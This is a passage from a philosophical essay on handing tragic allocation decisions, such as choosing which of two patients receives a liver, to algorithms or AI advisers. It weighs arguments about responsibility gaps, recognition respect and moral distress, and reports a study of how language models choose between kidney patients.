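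Wanting a marker is very different from caring whether B dies, and Véliz could say that the desires that matter morally are the ones people feel. As evidence, she points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse, and so, she thinks, cannot appreciate morality. But psychopaths are humans who lack particular emotions, and it is hard to know what their case implies about a machine that works quite differently. Véliz also argues that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and run them escape responsibility. That is a good reason not to blame a program, but it doesn't show whether a program could be an agent.

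This dispute matters little for the allocation systems now in use, because a formula with 22 inputs has no moral concepts on either philosopher's account. Véliz concludes that algorithms are tools and that people are responsible for the tools they create and manage. On this view, a hospital may use an algorithm.

Her view also applies to institutions, because a hospital itself feels nothing either. Semler notes that many philosophers still count corporations as moral agents, and that defenders of the consciousness requirement can reply that corporations have conscious members. If that reply is right, a hospital can act for moral reasons only through its staff, and it could automate so much that nobody capable of acting for a moral reason ever considered B.

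### What a doctor or official owes the person refused

Susienka's argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) would hold even if human experts agreed with every answer the system gave. It concerns people whose roles already give them duties to each other, such as a doctor and a patient or a judge and a defendant. One of her examples is a patient whose insurer will not cover a life-saving treatment.

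Susienka relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the regard owed to anyone simply as a person, whatever their merits. She argues that people facing such grave decisions receive this respect only if someone bears the moral weight of the decision. That person must endorse the judgement for this particular patient, knowing what it will mean for her life, and communicate it to her. Being available for blame if the judgement proves wrong is not enough. An AI system cannot meet this requirement, and a doctor who merely reports its output has not met it, so the patient does not receive recognition respect even if the refusal was sound.

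Susienka thinks the people who hand over these decisions lose something too. If they stop making hard judgements, they may stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society and lose the abilities that responsibility requires. She supports this prediction of moral deskilling with John Dewey's philosophy rather than observations of people at work.

Arguments from incapacity weaken as systems improve, because each fall in the error rate means that more patients lose out if a hospital insists on human selection. Susienka's argument does not weaken in this way, because it does not depend on the system making mistakes. It does include a claim about capacity, that AI lacks the self-consciousness and shared vulnerability needed to recognise anyone. But she adds that even a machine that could bear the weight of the decision would lack the doctor's relationship with the patient, so people might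 still be wrong to hand the decision over.

One of her supporting points would also count against ordinary medical advice. She objects that a statistical system judges a patient by people who resemble the patient in limited respects, and she says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But a surgeon who tells B that she would probably gain seven years is also relying on earlier patients' outcomes, and B would be foolish to ignore that advice. B can fairly ask the surgeon to look for anything that sets her apart from those patients, but not to disregard their outcomes.

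Some patients will care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it. Someone who does not yet know whether she will be in A's position or B's has good reason to prefer a system that misdirects 5 livers in a hundred to surgeons who misdirect 20. Susienka accepts part of this objection. She would not stop people who have suffered biased treatment from choosing an AI judge. She also allows that an automated decision may sometimes be the best option overall, but she claims that something is lost even then.

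That claim is modest enough to withstand the objection, but it doesn't establish how many misdirected livers a hospital should accept for the sake of recognition. Susienka leaves it to public deliberation to determine which decisions people should have a right to have made by a human. A hospital could often avoid the trade-off by keeping the system's ranking and giving staff time to explain the result and answer for it.

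Susienka considers a compromise in which a person checks the system's output and signs it, but she doubts that many would overrule the system. Quoting Karen Yeung's 2019 report for the Council of Europe, she warns that they may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system over which they had little control. A doctor who signs fifty refusals without opening a file has not endorsed any of them, and the same is true of a doctor with no computer who copies fifty refusals from a checklist. By Susienka's argument, neither doctor acts ethically, but a doctor who used a score and then considered the patient properly could.

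Scarce organs raise a difficulty that Susienka's examples of a single doctor and patient do not. A's surgeon has a duty of care to A, and B's surgeon has one to B, so neither is well placed to choose fairly between them. That is a good reason to take the ranking away from both, but it leaves B's surgeon answering for a result she did not reach. Susienka's wording allows for this because it requires someone to endorse the judgement, and a surgeon can endorse the result of a rule she thinks fair even if she had no power to change that result. If she thinks the rule unfair, she can hardly endorse the result, but she can tell B so and raise her objection with the people who set the rule.

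### What remains once the score is known

At a weight of 0.1, the program's work ends with A on 9.2 and B on 8.4. Nobody has yet received a liver.

Someone has to check whether the numbers describe these two people. Suppose B joined the list a year late because a clinic lost her referral. The committee included waiting time to be fair to people who had needed a liver for a long time, and it used months on the list to measure that. If the hospital counts the lost year, B has waited 26 months, her score is 7 + 2.6 = 9.6, and she comes first.

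A program could make this correction if it had the date of the original referral, and a more capable system might find the date in B's file unprompted. Whether to count the lost year would still be a moral question. The delay was not B's fault, but other patients' referrals may also have been lost without anyone discovering it, and A would lose the liver because of a clinic he never visited. The committee's formula does not settle this question, and someone who knows only how to calculate the score cannot answer it.

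Suppose the hospital decides against counting the year. Someone still has to ask A whether he wants the operation and tell B that she will not get this liver. B may ask why two years of A's life count for more than her 14 months of waiting. Her surgeon can reply that A ranked first by score, which is true but gives B no reasons she could dispute. Or the surgeon can explain why the committee gave waiting so little weight, say whether she agrees, and listen to B's response. Only the second reply comes close to bearing the moral weight, and the surgeon can give it even though she cannot redirect the liver. It will be harder on her, and Danaher would count relief from that burden as a point in favour of delegation.

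The conversation may also affect the next allocation. Susienka borrows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's idea that in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A surgeon who has explained the weight of 0.1 to ten patients like B may come to think it is too low. She can then take their objections to the committee, which might otherwise see only survival figures.

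## The case for using AI to support deliberation

A surgeon can take full responsibility for a decision and still decide badly because she is tired or rushed. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who had to choose at 3 a.m. which of his patients would receive a kidney from a donor who had just died. He had only a few minutes, which was not enough to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of the patients more than others. Members of hospital ethics committees also rarely have time to review everything, and some may listen to certain colleagues more than others.

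Supporters of using AI to aid deliberation think it can help decision-makers notice facts and mistakes they would otherwise miss, while leaving the decision to them. These supporters can accept much of the argument that computing an allocation is not acting ethically, because a program can be useful without caring about patients. For example, it can remind patient B's surgeon that a clinic lost her referral for a year.

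### A model of the surgeon's own judgement

People who disagree about what is right often agree about what makes a judgement unreliable, such as ignorance, confusion, overwhelming emotion or bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a computer to predict what a person would judge without these influences. They don't program a moral theory into it, because people would dispute the choice of theory. Nor do they let it search for patterns in raw descriptions of cases, because it would need enormous amounts of data and might give no reasons that anyone could recognise. Their method has six steps:

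1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They clarify the answers, add features that moral theorists consider relevant, and check the list with new respondents.
3. They present pairs of patients in which these features conflict. Respondents choose one patient or flip a coin.
4. A program fits a model to each person's choices and tests it on choices it has not seen.
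5. The researchers correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.
6. The surgeon makes up her mind, then compares her choice with what the corrected model predicts she would choose.

In early surveys, most respondents agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. They were divided over criminal records, mental health and the number of people who depend on the patient. People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count, so the researchers infer the weights from people's choices.

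The fifth step is the most ambitious. Leaving race out of the descriptions does not remove every racial bias, because a postcode can reveal a patient's race. The researchers would therefore also compare how often the model favours black patients with how often it favours white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model. They would measure the effect of ignorance by giving respondents more information and seeing whether their choices changed. They would test for confusion by describing patients by three features and then by nine. If someone gives a feature great weight only in the longer descriptions, the extra detail may have confused them.

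Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all these corrections. Somebody also has to decide which extra facts to show people, and emphasizing waiting patients' suffering could shift their choices as much as emphasizing survival rates.

### An inconsistency at three in the morning

Suppose the same surgeon treats A and B, the two patients who need one liver, and has to choose between them at night. A would gain 9 years of life and has waited 2 months, while B would gain 7 years and has waited 14 months. Weeks earlier, on a quiet afternoon, the surgeon judged three invented pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient would gain more years and the other had waited longer.

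| Extra years for one patient | Extra months waited by the other | Her choice | What this implies about *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | longer wait | above 0.125 |
| 5 | 20 | more years | below 0.25 |
| 3 | 15 | longer wait | above 0.2 |

As before, *w* is the number of years of life that one month of waiting is worth, and each limit on *w* is the extra years divided by the extra months. The three choices put *w* between 0.2 and 0.25. B scores higher than A throughout that range (9.8 to 9.4 when *w* is 0.2, and 10.5 to 9.5 when it is 0.25), so the model predicts that the surgeon will choose B. At 3 a.m. she chooses A, which implies that *w* is below 1/6, so no single value of *w* fits all four choices.

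The surgeon could have worked this out by hand, but not if she had judged hundreds of pairs that differed in nine ways. She cannot learn from the model which choice was the mistake. If she favoured A because she had a pleasant talk with him yesterday, she should probably switch to B. But A may have a small child, which the invented pairs left out, or she may now think that waiting matters less than she used to. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say only that disagreement gives her a reason to stop and reflect, and perhaps to consult an ethics committee if there is time. Agreement would justify more confidence in her choice.

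The warning is more useful the better the model predicts her choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used records of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. They fitted a small neural network to 20 of each person's choices, and it correctly predicted 82 percent of the other 20.

Suppose the surgeon makes 100 decisions at night, and in 10 of them she chooses the patient she would have rejected on reflection. If the model predicts her considered choice 82 percent of the time, whether or not she is tired, its prediction will differ from her choice in about 8 of the 10 mistakes and about 16 of the 90 sound decisions. If she is warned each time they differ, about two in three warnings will be false alarms. Following the model every time would correct 8 mistakes but introduce 16 new ones. If she only reconsidered her choice after each warning,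 she could correct some mistakes without making all the new ones.

This is a good argument for using the model as support rather than obeying it, but it depends on the error rates. A surgeon who was wrong in 30 cases out of 100 would do better to obey the model, which would be wrong in only 18. In addition, the 82 percent figure comes from members of the public judging simple descriptions, and some of the failed predictions may reflect their own mistakes.

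### Advisers that answer and assistants that ask

The preference model learns a person's values from her choices. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that people can also instruct directly. The user states her values, and the adviser gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they fit those values. In one example, a diner who cares about animal welfare wants to find a suitable restaurant. If the user cannot state her principles, the adviser can ask what she would do in various situations and work out rules from her answers.

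The idea comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an ideal observer with complete knowledge of the facts and no personal interests or passions. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would also be detached but would start from the user's values, so two surgeons could receive opposite advice about A and B. Moral experts would set some limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal.

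Giubilini and Savulescu think the adviser would be especially useful when its advice seemed wrong. A surgeon might tell it that only years of life matter. The adviser might then recommend a patient who joined the list yesterday over one who has waited three years, because the newer patient would gain one more month of life. If she cannot accept that, she has learned that waiting time matters to her too. Philosophers call the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together "reflective equilibrium".

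Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, want a system that questions the user instead of answering for her. They object to letting machines make moral decisions, partly because this would prevent moral progress. A machine built on common nineteenth-century values would have kept applying that century's views about slavery and women. They also think computers lack the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement requires.

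*AI Moral Enhancement* summarizes a proposal for an assistant that would supply evidence, clarify concepts, check arguments, point out the user's limitations and advise her on carrying out her decision. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara calls an expanded version SocrAI and describes continuous questioning that develops the user's own ability to judge. Such an assistant could ask the surgeon why two extra years outweigh 12 months of waiting tonight when three extra years did not outweigh 15 months of waiting last month.

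These systems leave different amounts of work to the person. A surgeon with a preference model receives an answer to compare with her own and has to explain any difference. With Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, she has to supply the values and decide whether she can accept what follows from them. With the Socratic assistant, she also has to work out the answer herself. That gives her the most practice, but there is no time for a long dialogue while an organ deteriorates. The Socratic assistant would suit a committee that has three months to decide what *w* should be.

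Even an assistant that only asks questions is not neutral. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to judge whether the user's views are ethically plausible, and *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that this brings in moral content. The choice of questions matters too, because a surgeon asked about A's child is more likely to count the child in A's favour.

### Whether preferences can stand in for reasons

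One objection to the preference model is that a record of what people prefer does not justify anything. If most respondents would put former prisoners last, averaging their choices will also put former prisoners last, and a patient with an old conviction has no reason to accept that ranking.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg partly answer this objection. They treat the model's prediction only as evidence about what is right. The surgeon's model also comes from her own choices, so it doesn't hold her to an average. But the objection has more force against their broader programme, "artificial improved democracy", which would combine individual models into group models. They argue that the public has some right to see its values represented in public hospitals because it pays for them. That is a good reason to consult the public about *w*, but it doesn't show that the majority is right about former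 prisoners.

A model can also predict a person's choices but miss her reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Ten participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there are two children or one. Many said that weighing features described their thinking well but could not give exact weights.

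Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their views, and six were unsure of their judgements. This is a problem for a model that looks for inconsistencies. If the surgeon has thought harder about waiting time since that quiet afternoon, the model will flag the improved judgement as a lapse. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* raises a similar objection to advisers that start from a given set of values, because people often change their values and may not recognise all the ones they hold.

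Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to the surveys, which would let researchers record why someone chose a patient and whether they stood by that reason when questioned. The surgeon would also need those reasons to give B an answer she could dispute.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare their system to satellite navigation, which drivers often rightly trust over their instincts. But a driver who follows the instructions stops thinking about the route, so the comparison better fits a machine that people obey than one that helps them deliberate. Critics fear that users would lose their moral skills in the same way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call such dangers overblown, though they offer no evidence about people who have used a moral adviser for years.

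### Whether a confident answer closes the discussion

Any member of a hospital's staff can ask a chatbot for moral advice, without a purpose-built adviser. Some researchers are also building advisers from the language models behind chatbots, as *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes. If such a system confidently recommends one patient, a committee may stop debating too soon.

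Dickerson and colleagues, led by Hadi Hosseini of Pennsylvania State University, tested how language models choose between kidney patients. They presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They gave nine models the same choices that members of the public had faced in earlier experiments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and three versions of Gemini.

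In the first test, patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model was given 14 pairs of patients 60 times each. Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers, but several differed from the majority on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents. Its preference also changed in 5 of the 14 pairs when the researchers described patient B before patient A, although the order should not affect who lives. Reversing the order did not change any of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences.

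People's choices varied much more than a single model's repeated answers. About 17 percent of human choices went against the majority for that pair. For the eight models with a reported figure, 0.2 to 6.2 percent of answers differed from the model's usual choice. A committee of people would probably have included a dissenter, but a committee that asked one chatbot several times might never have received the opposing answer.

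The second test combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health into eight patient profiles, and compared the models' choices with those of 289 people. Most people put age before drinking, but they might still choose a 70-year-old if the 30-year-old drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the light drinker. In a further test, which used pairs of patients on which people had disagreed, the models tended to give more weight than people did to years of life gained and less to waiting time. In the liver example, this means a lower *w*, which favours A.

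The researchers then repeated the first test with the option of flipping a coin. The models rarely chose it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Further training only partly helped. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices, and the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from correctly predicting 58 percent of new choices to 77 percent. When a coin flip was an option, the trained models began to use it, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

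These results are stronger evidence against asking a general chatbot who should get a kidney than against Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal. When GPT-4o was given 20 of a person's choices as examples, it correctly predicted 57 percent of the rest, slightly fewer than without the examples. The small network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82 percent. The tests also used simplified cases and models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

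Designers can also make a system's answer less likely to end the discussion. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing several plausible recommendations, along with how often each comes up, and giving staff a real option to defer the decision. For A and B, a screen could show the weight at which their order changes, so a committee would know exactly what to argue about. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surgeon reaches her own view before she consults the model, so she has something to defend. If she saw the prediction first, she might just approve it.

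Hesitation is not always a virtue, however. Hosseini suggests in an interview with Fetzer (*Who gets the kidney?*, 2026) that people may express indecision "because they don't want to accept agency". A coin can relieve someone of a choice just as a computer can. One participant whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed hoped for that relief, saying that the computer could "do the cold math" and that a person who followed a fairly programmed one would not have to feel guilty. A surgeon who used the model as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg intend would not get this relief, because she would still have to choose between A and B herself.

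## The case that handing over a tragic choice can be right

The interviewee who wanted a computer to "do the cold math" hoped it would spare people guilt. Danaher thinks this relief is sometimes worth having, even if it leaves a responsibility gap. He argues that some choices are tragic, that every way of coping with them has drawbacks, and that machines reduce the drawbacks of delegating, which is one of those ways.

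### What a tragic choice leaves behind

Danaher illustrates tragic choices with a doctor who has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and time to save only one. The doctor has a duty to both, so she will fail one of them whatever she does.

Some philosophers deny that she fails anyone. They may argue that nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought implies can"), and she cannot save both. Or they may weigh the consequences and argue that if the younger patient would gain more years of healthy life, her duty is to save that patient, and she no longer has a duty to save the other.

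Bernard Williams answered such arguments by comparing conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the same summer in Aruba and in New York, and goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire. The doctor who saves one patient still feels her obligation to the other. Philosophers call what persists a moral remainder.

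The philosopher Lisa Tessman rejects "ought implies can". In *Rocks and Hard Places*, a post on an LSE blog, she observes that people caught in dilemmas often feel they have failed morally, and she takes this as a hint that morality can demand the impossible. In *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers*, written for The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes an aid worker who hands out all his food, water and medicine, then turns away dozens of people whose needs he still believes he is responsible for meeting. She writes of failures "from which there can be no recovery" in a book quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

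Feelings alone are weak evidence, since people often feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Danaher adds two theoretical reasons. The first is that values such as freedom and wellbeing may differ so much in kind that more of one cannot make up for less of another. The second is that every person is unique, so a hospital does not fulfil its duty to patient B by saving patient A. The second reason fits allocation better. If A and B would each gain 8 years from a liver and had each waited 6 months, no values would be in conflict, but one of them would still go without it.

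Danaher thinks his argument may survive even if these theories are false, because it may be enough that choices seem tragic or that people are unsure whether they are. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it still matters whether the choices are tragic or only seem so. A surgeon who stops feeling the remaining obligation to B has lost nothing that matters if that obligation is an illusion, but if it is real, making the surgeon feel better does not fulfil it.

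### Three ways of coping, and a committee in Seattle

According to Danaher, people cope with a tragic choice by persuading themselves that it was not tragic, delegating it, or making it themselves and living with the consequences. A committee in Seattle in the early 1960s used all three approaches to some extent.

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm so that staff could connect it to a dialysis machine repeatedly. People whose kidneys had failed could now live for years, but treatment cost $15,000 a year and there were very few places. Scribner (2002) recalled that a committee of physicians judged who was medically and psychiatrically suitable, and seven anonymous people then chose among those who were. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) reported in *Life* magazine that the seven were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a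 state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

The doctors told them there were no guidelines. On medical advice they excluded children and anyone over 45, and they decided for themselves to exclude people from other states. They compared the remaining candidates on factors such as income, number of dependents, education and "future potential".

Alexander pieced together one meeting from members' memories. The committee had two places and five candidates. The banker proposed starting with a housewife from Walla Walla, whose husband had no money to move the family to Seattle. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children over the housewife, a chemist and an accountant.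 Alexander concluded that a candidate would do well to father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease. According to the magazine Governing, the committee chose 10 of the first 17 patients it saw, and the other seven died.

*God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) recounts how bioethicists condemned this use of "social worth" as discriminatory and mocked the committee as a "God panel". In *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), the American Medical Association now rejects social worth as a basis for allocation. The committee's record casts some doubt on the idea that personal judgement is kinder than a formula. Its members were conscientious volunteers who agonised over their choices, yet they still marked people down for being poor. The example is limited, though, because they judged candidates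 from files, without meeting them and, at their own request, without knowing their names.

The banker coped partly by redescribing what he was doing. He told Alexander that the committee was only "picking guinea pigs for experimental purposes", not making a moral choice, and admitted that this was how he rationalised being on it. Danaher calls this strategy illusionism. It spares people distress and lets them get on with the work, but it rewards ignorance and may stop working when the conflict recurs.

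The doctors coped by delegating. The housewife on the committee called the committee "a buffer for the medical profession", and the surgeon said he slept better after a committee decision than after deciding about one of his own patients. But some of the distress passed to the committee members. When the surgeon heard that a patient they had passed over had died, he felt deep regret and "the dreadful doubt" that they had chosen the wrong man. Danaher's modern example is the content moderators Facebook employs to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. He also worries that people who always delegate never develop moral judgement of their own.

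The minister came closest to taking personal responsibility for the choice. He often wondered what he would say if he met a man he had voted against, and decided he would face him and give his reasons. Danaher grants that taking responsibility in this way builds moral character, but worries that it can bring great distress and unfair blame. Every option in a tragic choice fails somebody, so anyone who wanted a different outcome can accuse the person who chose.

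### Lotteries, juries and markets

At its first meeting the Seattle committee seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon nearly voted for it. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied such methods in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. They distinguished first-order decisions, about how much of a scarce good to provide, from second-order decisions, about who gets it. They found that every way of making the second-order decision damages some value that society claims to hold.

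A market puts a price on lives that people call priceless, and it favours those who can pay. A political body has to state publicly whose claims come last. A lottery avoids these problems, but Bobbitt, restating the book's argument in Time in 2020, called lotteries "anti-scientific" because they ignore what doctors know about each patient's prospects. The book also considers juries, which the Seattle committee closely resembled. A jury decides case by case and gives no reasons, so society doesn't have to announce a rule about whose life matters more, but the people it turns down can't tell whether it treated similar cases alike.

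According to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, Calabresi and Bobbitt found each pure method untenable and thought that societies most often cycle between methods. Bobbitt explains that a society may switch to strengthen the values it has been neglecting. He adds that less admirable societies use subterfuge to hide that they are choosing at all. He did not expect subterfuge to last in the pandemic, because people would collect the data and see whom the hospitals had let die.

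The end of the Seattle committee's work suggests a drawback of delegation that Danaher does not consider. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, a programme that Ross describes as a response to the Seattle policy. Legislators had changed the first-order decision about how much treatment to provide. They badly underestimated the price, which rose from $280 million a year for 10,000 patients when the law passed to $39.5 billion for 382,000 patients in 2008. If Ross is right about the cause, the ugliness of choosing between patients helped to bring about the funding that ended the need for it. If a machine had quietly ranked the same patients, *Life* would have had no minister or banker to interview, and Congress might have felt less pressure. This matters most where money can relieve the shortage, which it does more readily for dialysis machines than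 for livers.

### Sparing the doctor at the bedside

When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in 2020, many planners again tried to take the choice away from the treating doctors. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that 15 of 26 states' guidelines recommended that each hospital form a triage committee independent of patient care. These states hoped the committees would be more objective, free doctors from divided loyalties, and reduce moral distress, the anguish of clinicians who believe they have failed morally, often in ways they could not have avoided.

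One physician quoted in *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak* felt like a judge playing God and said, "I became like a robot to survive." In *Ethics Education in COVID-19*, medical students who discussed ventilators wanted a committee to take "the burden of guilt" from the treating doctor and wanted risk scores to be calculated automatically.

But someone has to sit on the committee. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* describes rehearsals in Washington State, in which members tried to keep their compassion for individual patients and sometimes felt that the task went against their professional values, even though the cases were simulated. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* warns that a separate team can also injure bedside staff further, for instance if others blame them for a decision to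 stop treatment that they did not share.

These accounts support Danaher's claim that delegating to humans shifts the burden to other people, but they don't show how much relief a working committee gives. Ontario and Alberta, for example, never put their triage frameworks into effect, although intensive-care staff said in *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* that the prospect alone had frightened people.

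### What a machine changes

Danaher's case rests on the fact that a machine can rank patients without feeling distress afterwards. People who delegate a tragic choice to a machine get the benefits of delegation without passing the distress to a committee or a content moderator. But if the outcome is then traced back to them, they bear that distress after all, so the benefits depend on accepting a responsibility gap.

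He most wants to remove forward-looking responsibility. People would agree beforehand that it was not their job to make this choice or bear its moral costs, so blaming them afterwards would be inappropriate.

Danaher defends delegation only for tragic choices, and only when people are confident that the system is reliable and takes the moral trade-offs into account. He grants that people's moral capacities may weaken if they delegate too much, so he says people must keep enough hard decisions for themselves. His argument would fail for a machine that could suffer.

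These limits rule out some of the systems in use. If the 49 errors that the Nebraska man's father listed in his son's assessment were real, the son was not the victim of a tragic choice, because correcting them would not have wronged anybody. But requiring a choice to be tragic excludes less than it seems to, because Danaher thinks tragic choices are everywhere in human life. His examples include choosing between two charities, or between spending on health and on education. By that definition, almost any budget cut would qualify. Most of the limits on delegation therefore have to come from his other conditions, and he leaves people to work out case by case how much delegation is too much.

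### Danaher's four critics

Danaher considers four criticisms. The simplest is that a coin does not suffer either, so a lottery could make the choice instead. The legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky argue that institutions should often draw lots when claims are equally strong and time is short. In *Random Justice* (1999), Duxbury likewise argues that people have underestimated lotteries as a way of making legal decisions. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes appropriate, but says that in many tragic choices the claims are not so evenly matched, and people then want something that can weigh the considerations.

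The liver example partly supports him. Patient A would gain 9 years and patient B would gain 7, so tossing a coin saves 8 years on average, while always choosing the patient with more to gain saves 9. Across a hundred such pairs, tossing a coin would save about a hundred fewer years of life. If years of life are all that matters, that is a strong reason to weigh the claims.

It is a weaker reason if waiting matters too, since a weight of 0.1 favours A and a weight of 0.2 favours B. If both weights are reasonable, choosing between them is about as arbitrary as tossing a coin, but the resulting score, unlike a coin toss, seems to show that one patient's claim is weaker. A hospital that trusts the score may therefore return to illusionism, the strategy Danaher likes least. It could avoid this by using the score when every reasonable weight favours the same patient and drawing lots otherwise.

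The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people cannot get rid of responsibility by delegating. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for an allocation they made themselves, he sees no reason they should be less responsible for one they told a machine to make. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is a separate act, which may be blameless even if the outcome is not. He compares delegating to two farmers asking an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He adds that nobody should have to take the blame for a tragic outcome, so nothing valuable is lost if a machine removes that blame.

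The arbitrator is a poor model for a machine. Unlike the farmers, who both agreed to the arbitration, B agreed to nothing, and the program cannot answer her as an arbitrator could by hearing the farmers and explaining the award. Danaher's other reply is better, but it only covers blame, and the hospital may still owe B an explanation.

Others fear that Danaher's argument excuses agency laundering, in which people use a process that looks neutral to hide their part in an outcome. Danaher answers that if no one ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, there is nothing of value to launder. He admits that dishonest people could call any choice tragic, so he wants open deliberation before anyone delegates a choice. He suggests that if delegation causes unexpected harm, social insurance funds could compensate the victims without holding any individual liable.

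Open deliberation would help, provided the people who benefit from calling a choice tragic are not the only ones who decide whether it is. The home-care director who adjusted a formula until it saved a tenth of her budget might sincerely call her position tragic. Her clients would want someone else to check whether the money really could not be found. They might receive some money from an insurance fund, but they would not learn from it why they lost their care.

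The last criticism is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to state trade-offs precisely, whereas a human official can leave them vague. Danaher concedes that some systems expose trade-offs. But designers can build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how, and he thinks this opacity is sometimes an advantage because it makes delegation less painful.

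This is his least convincing reply. It is hard to reconcile with his own condition that people should be confident the system takes the trade-offs into account, although they could test an opaque system on sample cases. It also helps the surgeon but disadvantages B, who cannot challenge a weight that nobody can see or learn that her lost referral decided the outcome.

Danaher accepts that choosing how to cope with a tragic choice is itself a tragic choice, because people who delegate still lose the value of taking responsibility. He calls this a "meta-tragedy". But the losses he considers fall mainly on the people who decide.

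### Whether regret is a burden or something owed

Suppose the surgeon lets a machine choose between A and B and then sleeps soundly. It isn't obvious that B has lost anything. She would not live longer if the surgeon lay awake, and a surgeon worn down by guilt may treat the next patient worse. *How Should One Feel?* argues that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt or remorse after a moral dilemma, because she would see that her moral role was marginal even if her causal role was not. On this view, the shortage is to blame for B's death, and the surgeon's regret is a mistake that a good system might correct.

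Williams gives a reason for doubt with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort the driver by telling him, rightly, that he is not to blame. But they would think less of him if he agreed too readily and felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret". B's family might similarly think less of a surgeon who cheerfully told them that the computer had decided.

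In *Moral distress in health care* (2020), Tessman explains how both reactions can be right by distinguishing whether a feeling is fitting from whether blame is fair. A nurse who could not save everyone may have failed to do something morality required of her, and her anguish is then fitting because it correctly represents that failure. It would still be unfair for anyone, including the nurse herself, to blame her. Tessman therefore objects to comforting clinicians by telling them they were not responsible at all.

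Danaher's strongest argument is about unfair blame, but a hospital doesn't need a machine to stop blaming staff who choose carefully between bad options. Danaher replies that people are so used to blaming each other and themselves for tragic outcomes that breaking the habit may take something as disruptive as autonomous machines. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it, and people might instead blame whoever bought the machine.

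If Tessman is right, B is owed something, but it need not be the surgeon's misery. Regret matters to B mostly because of what it leads people to do. Someone who regrets failing her will tell her that she had a real claim to the liver, explain why it went to A, and keep looking for another. An institution can require its staff to do these things whatever they feel, and doing them comes close to what Susienka means by bearing the moral weight of a decision. A hospital could let a machine rank the patients, protect its surgeons from blame, and still require all three, but it could not also tell B that the choice was nobody's.

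Human delegates can neglect these duties just as easily. The Seattle minister was willing to explain his reasons to a man he had voted against. But the committee knew candidates only by number and kept its members anonymous, so such a man could not have known whom to ask.

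## The case that people remain responsible for what the system does

The man in Seattle could not have known whom to ask, but any of the seven people who voted on his case could have answered him. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that some machines do harm that no person can answer for. Many philosophers have replied that there are still people who can answer for it, although they disagree about what those people owe.

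### How a learning machine could leave nobody responsible

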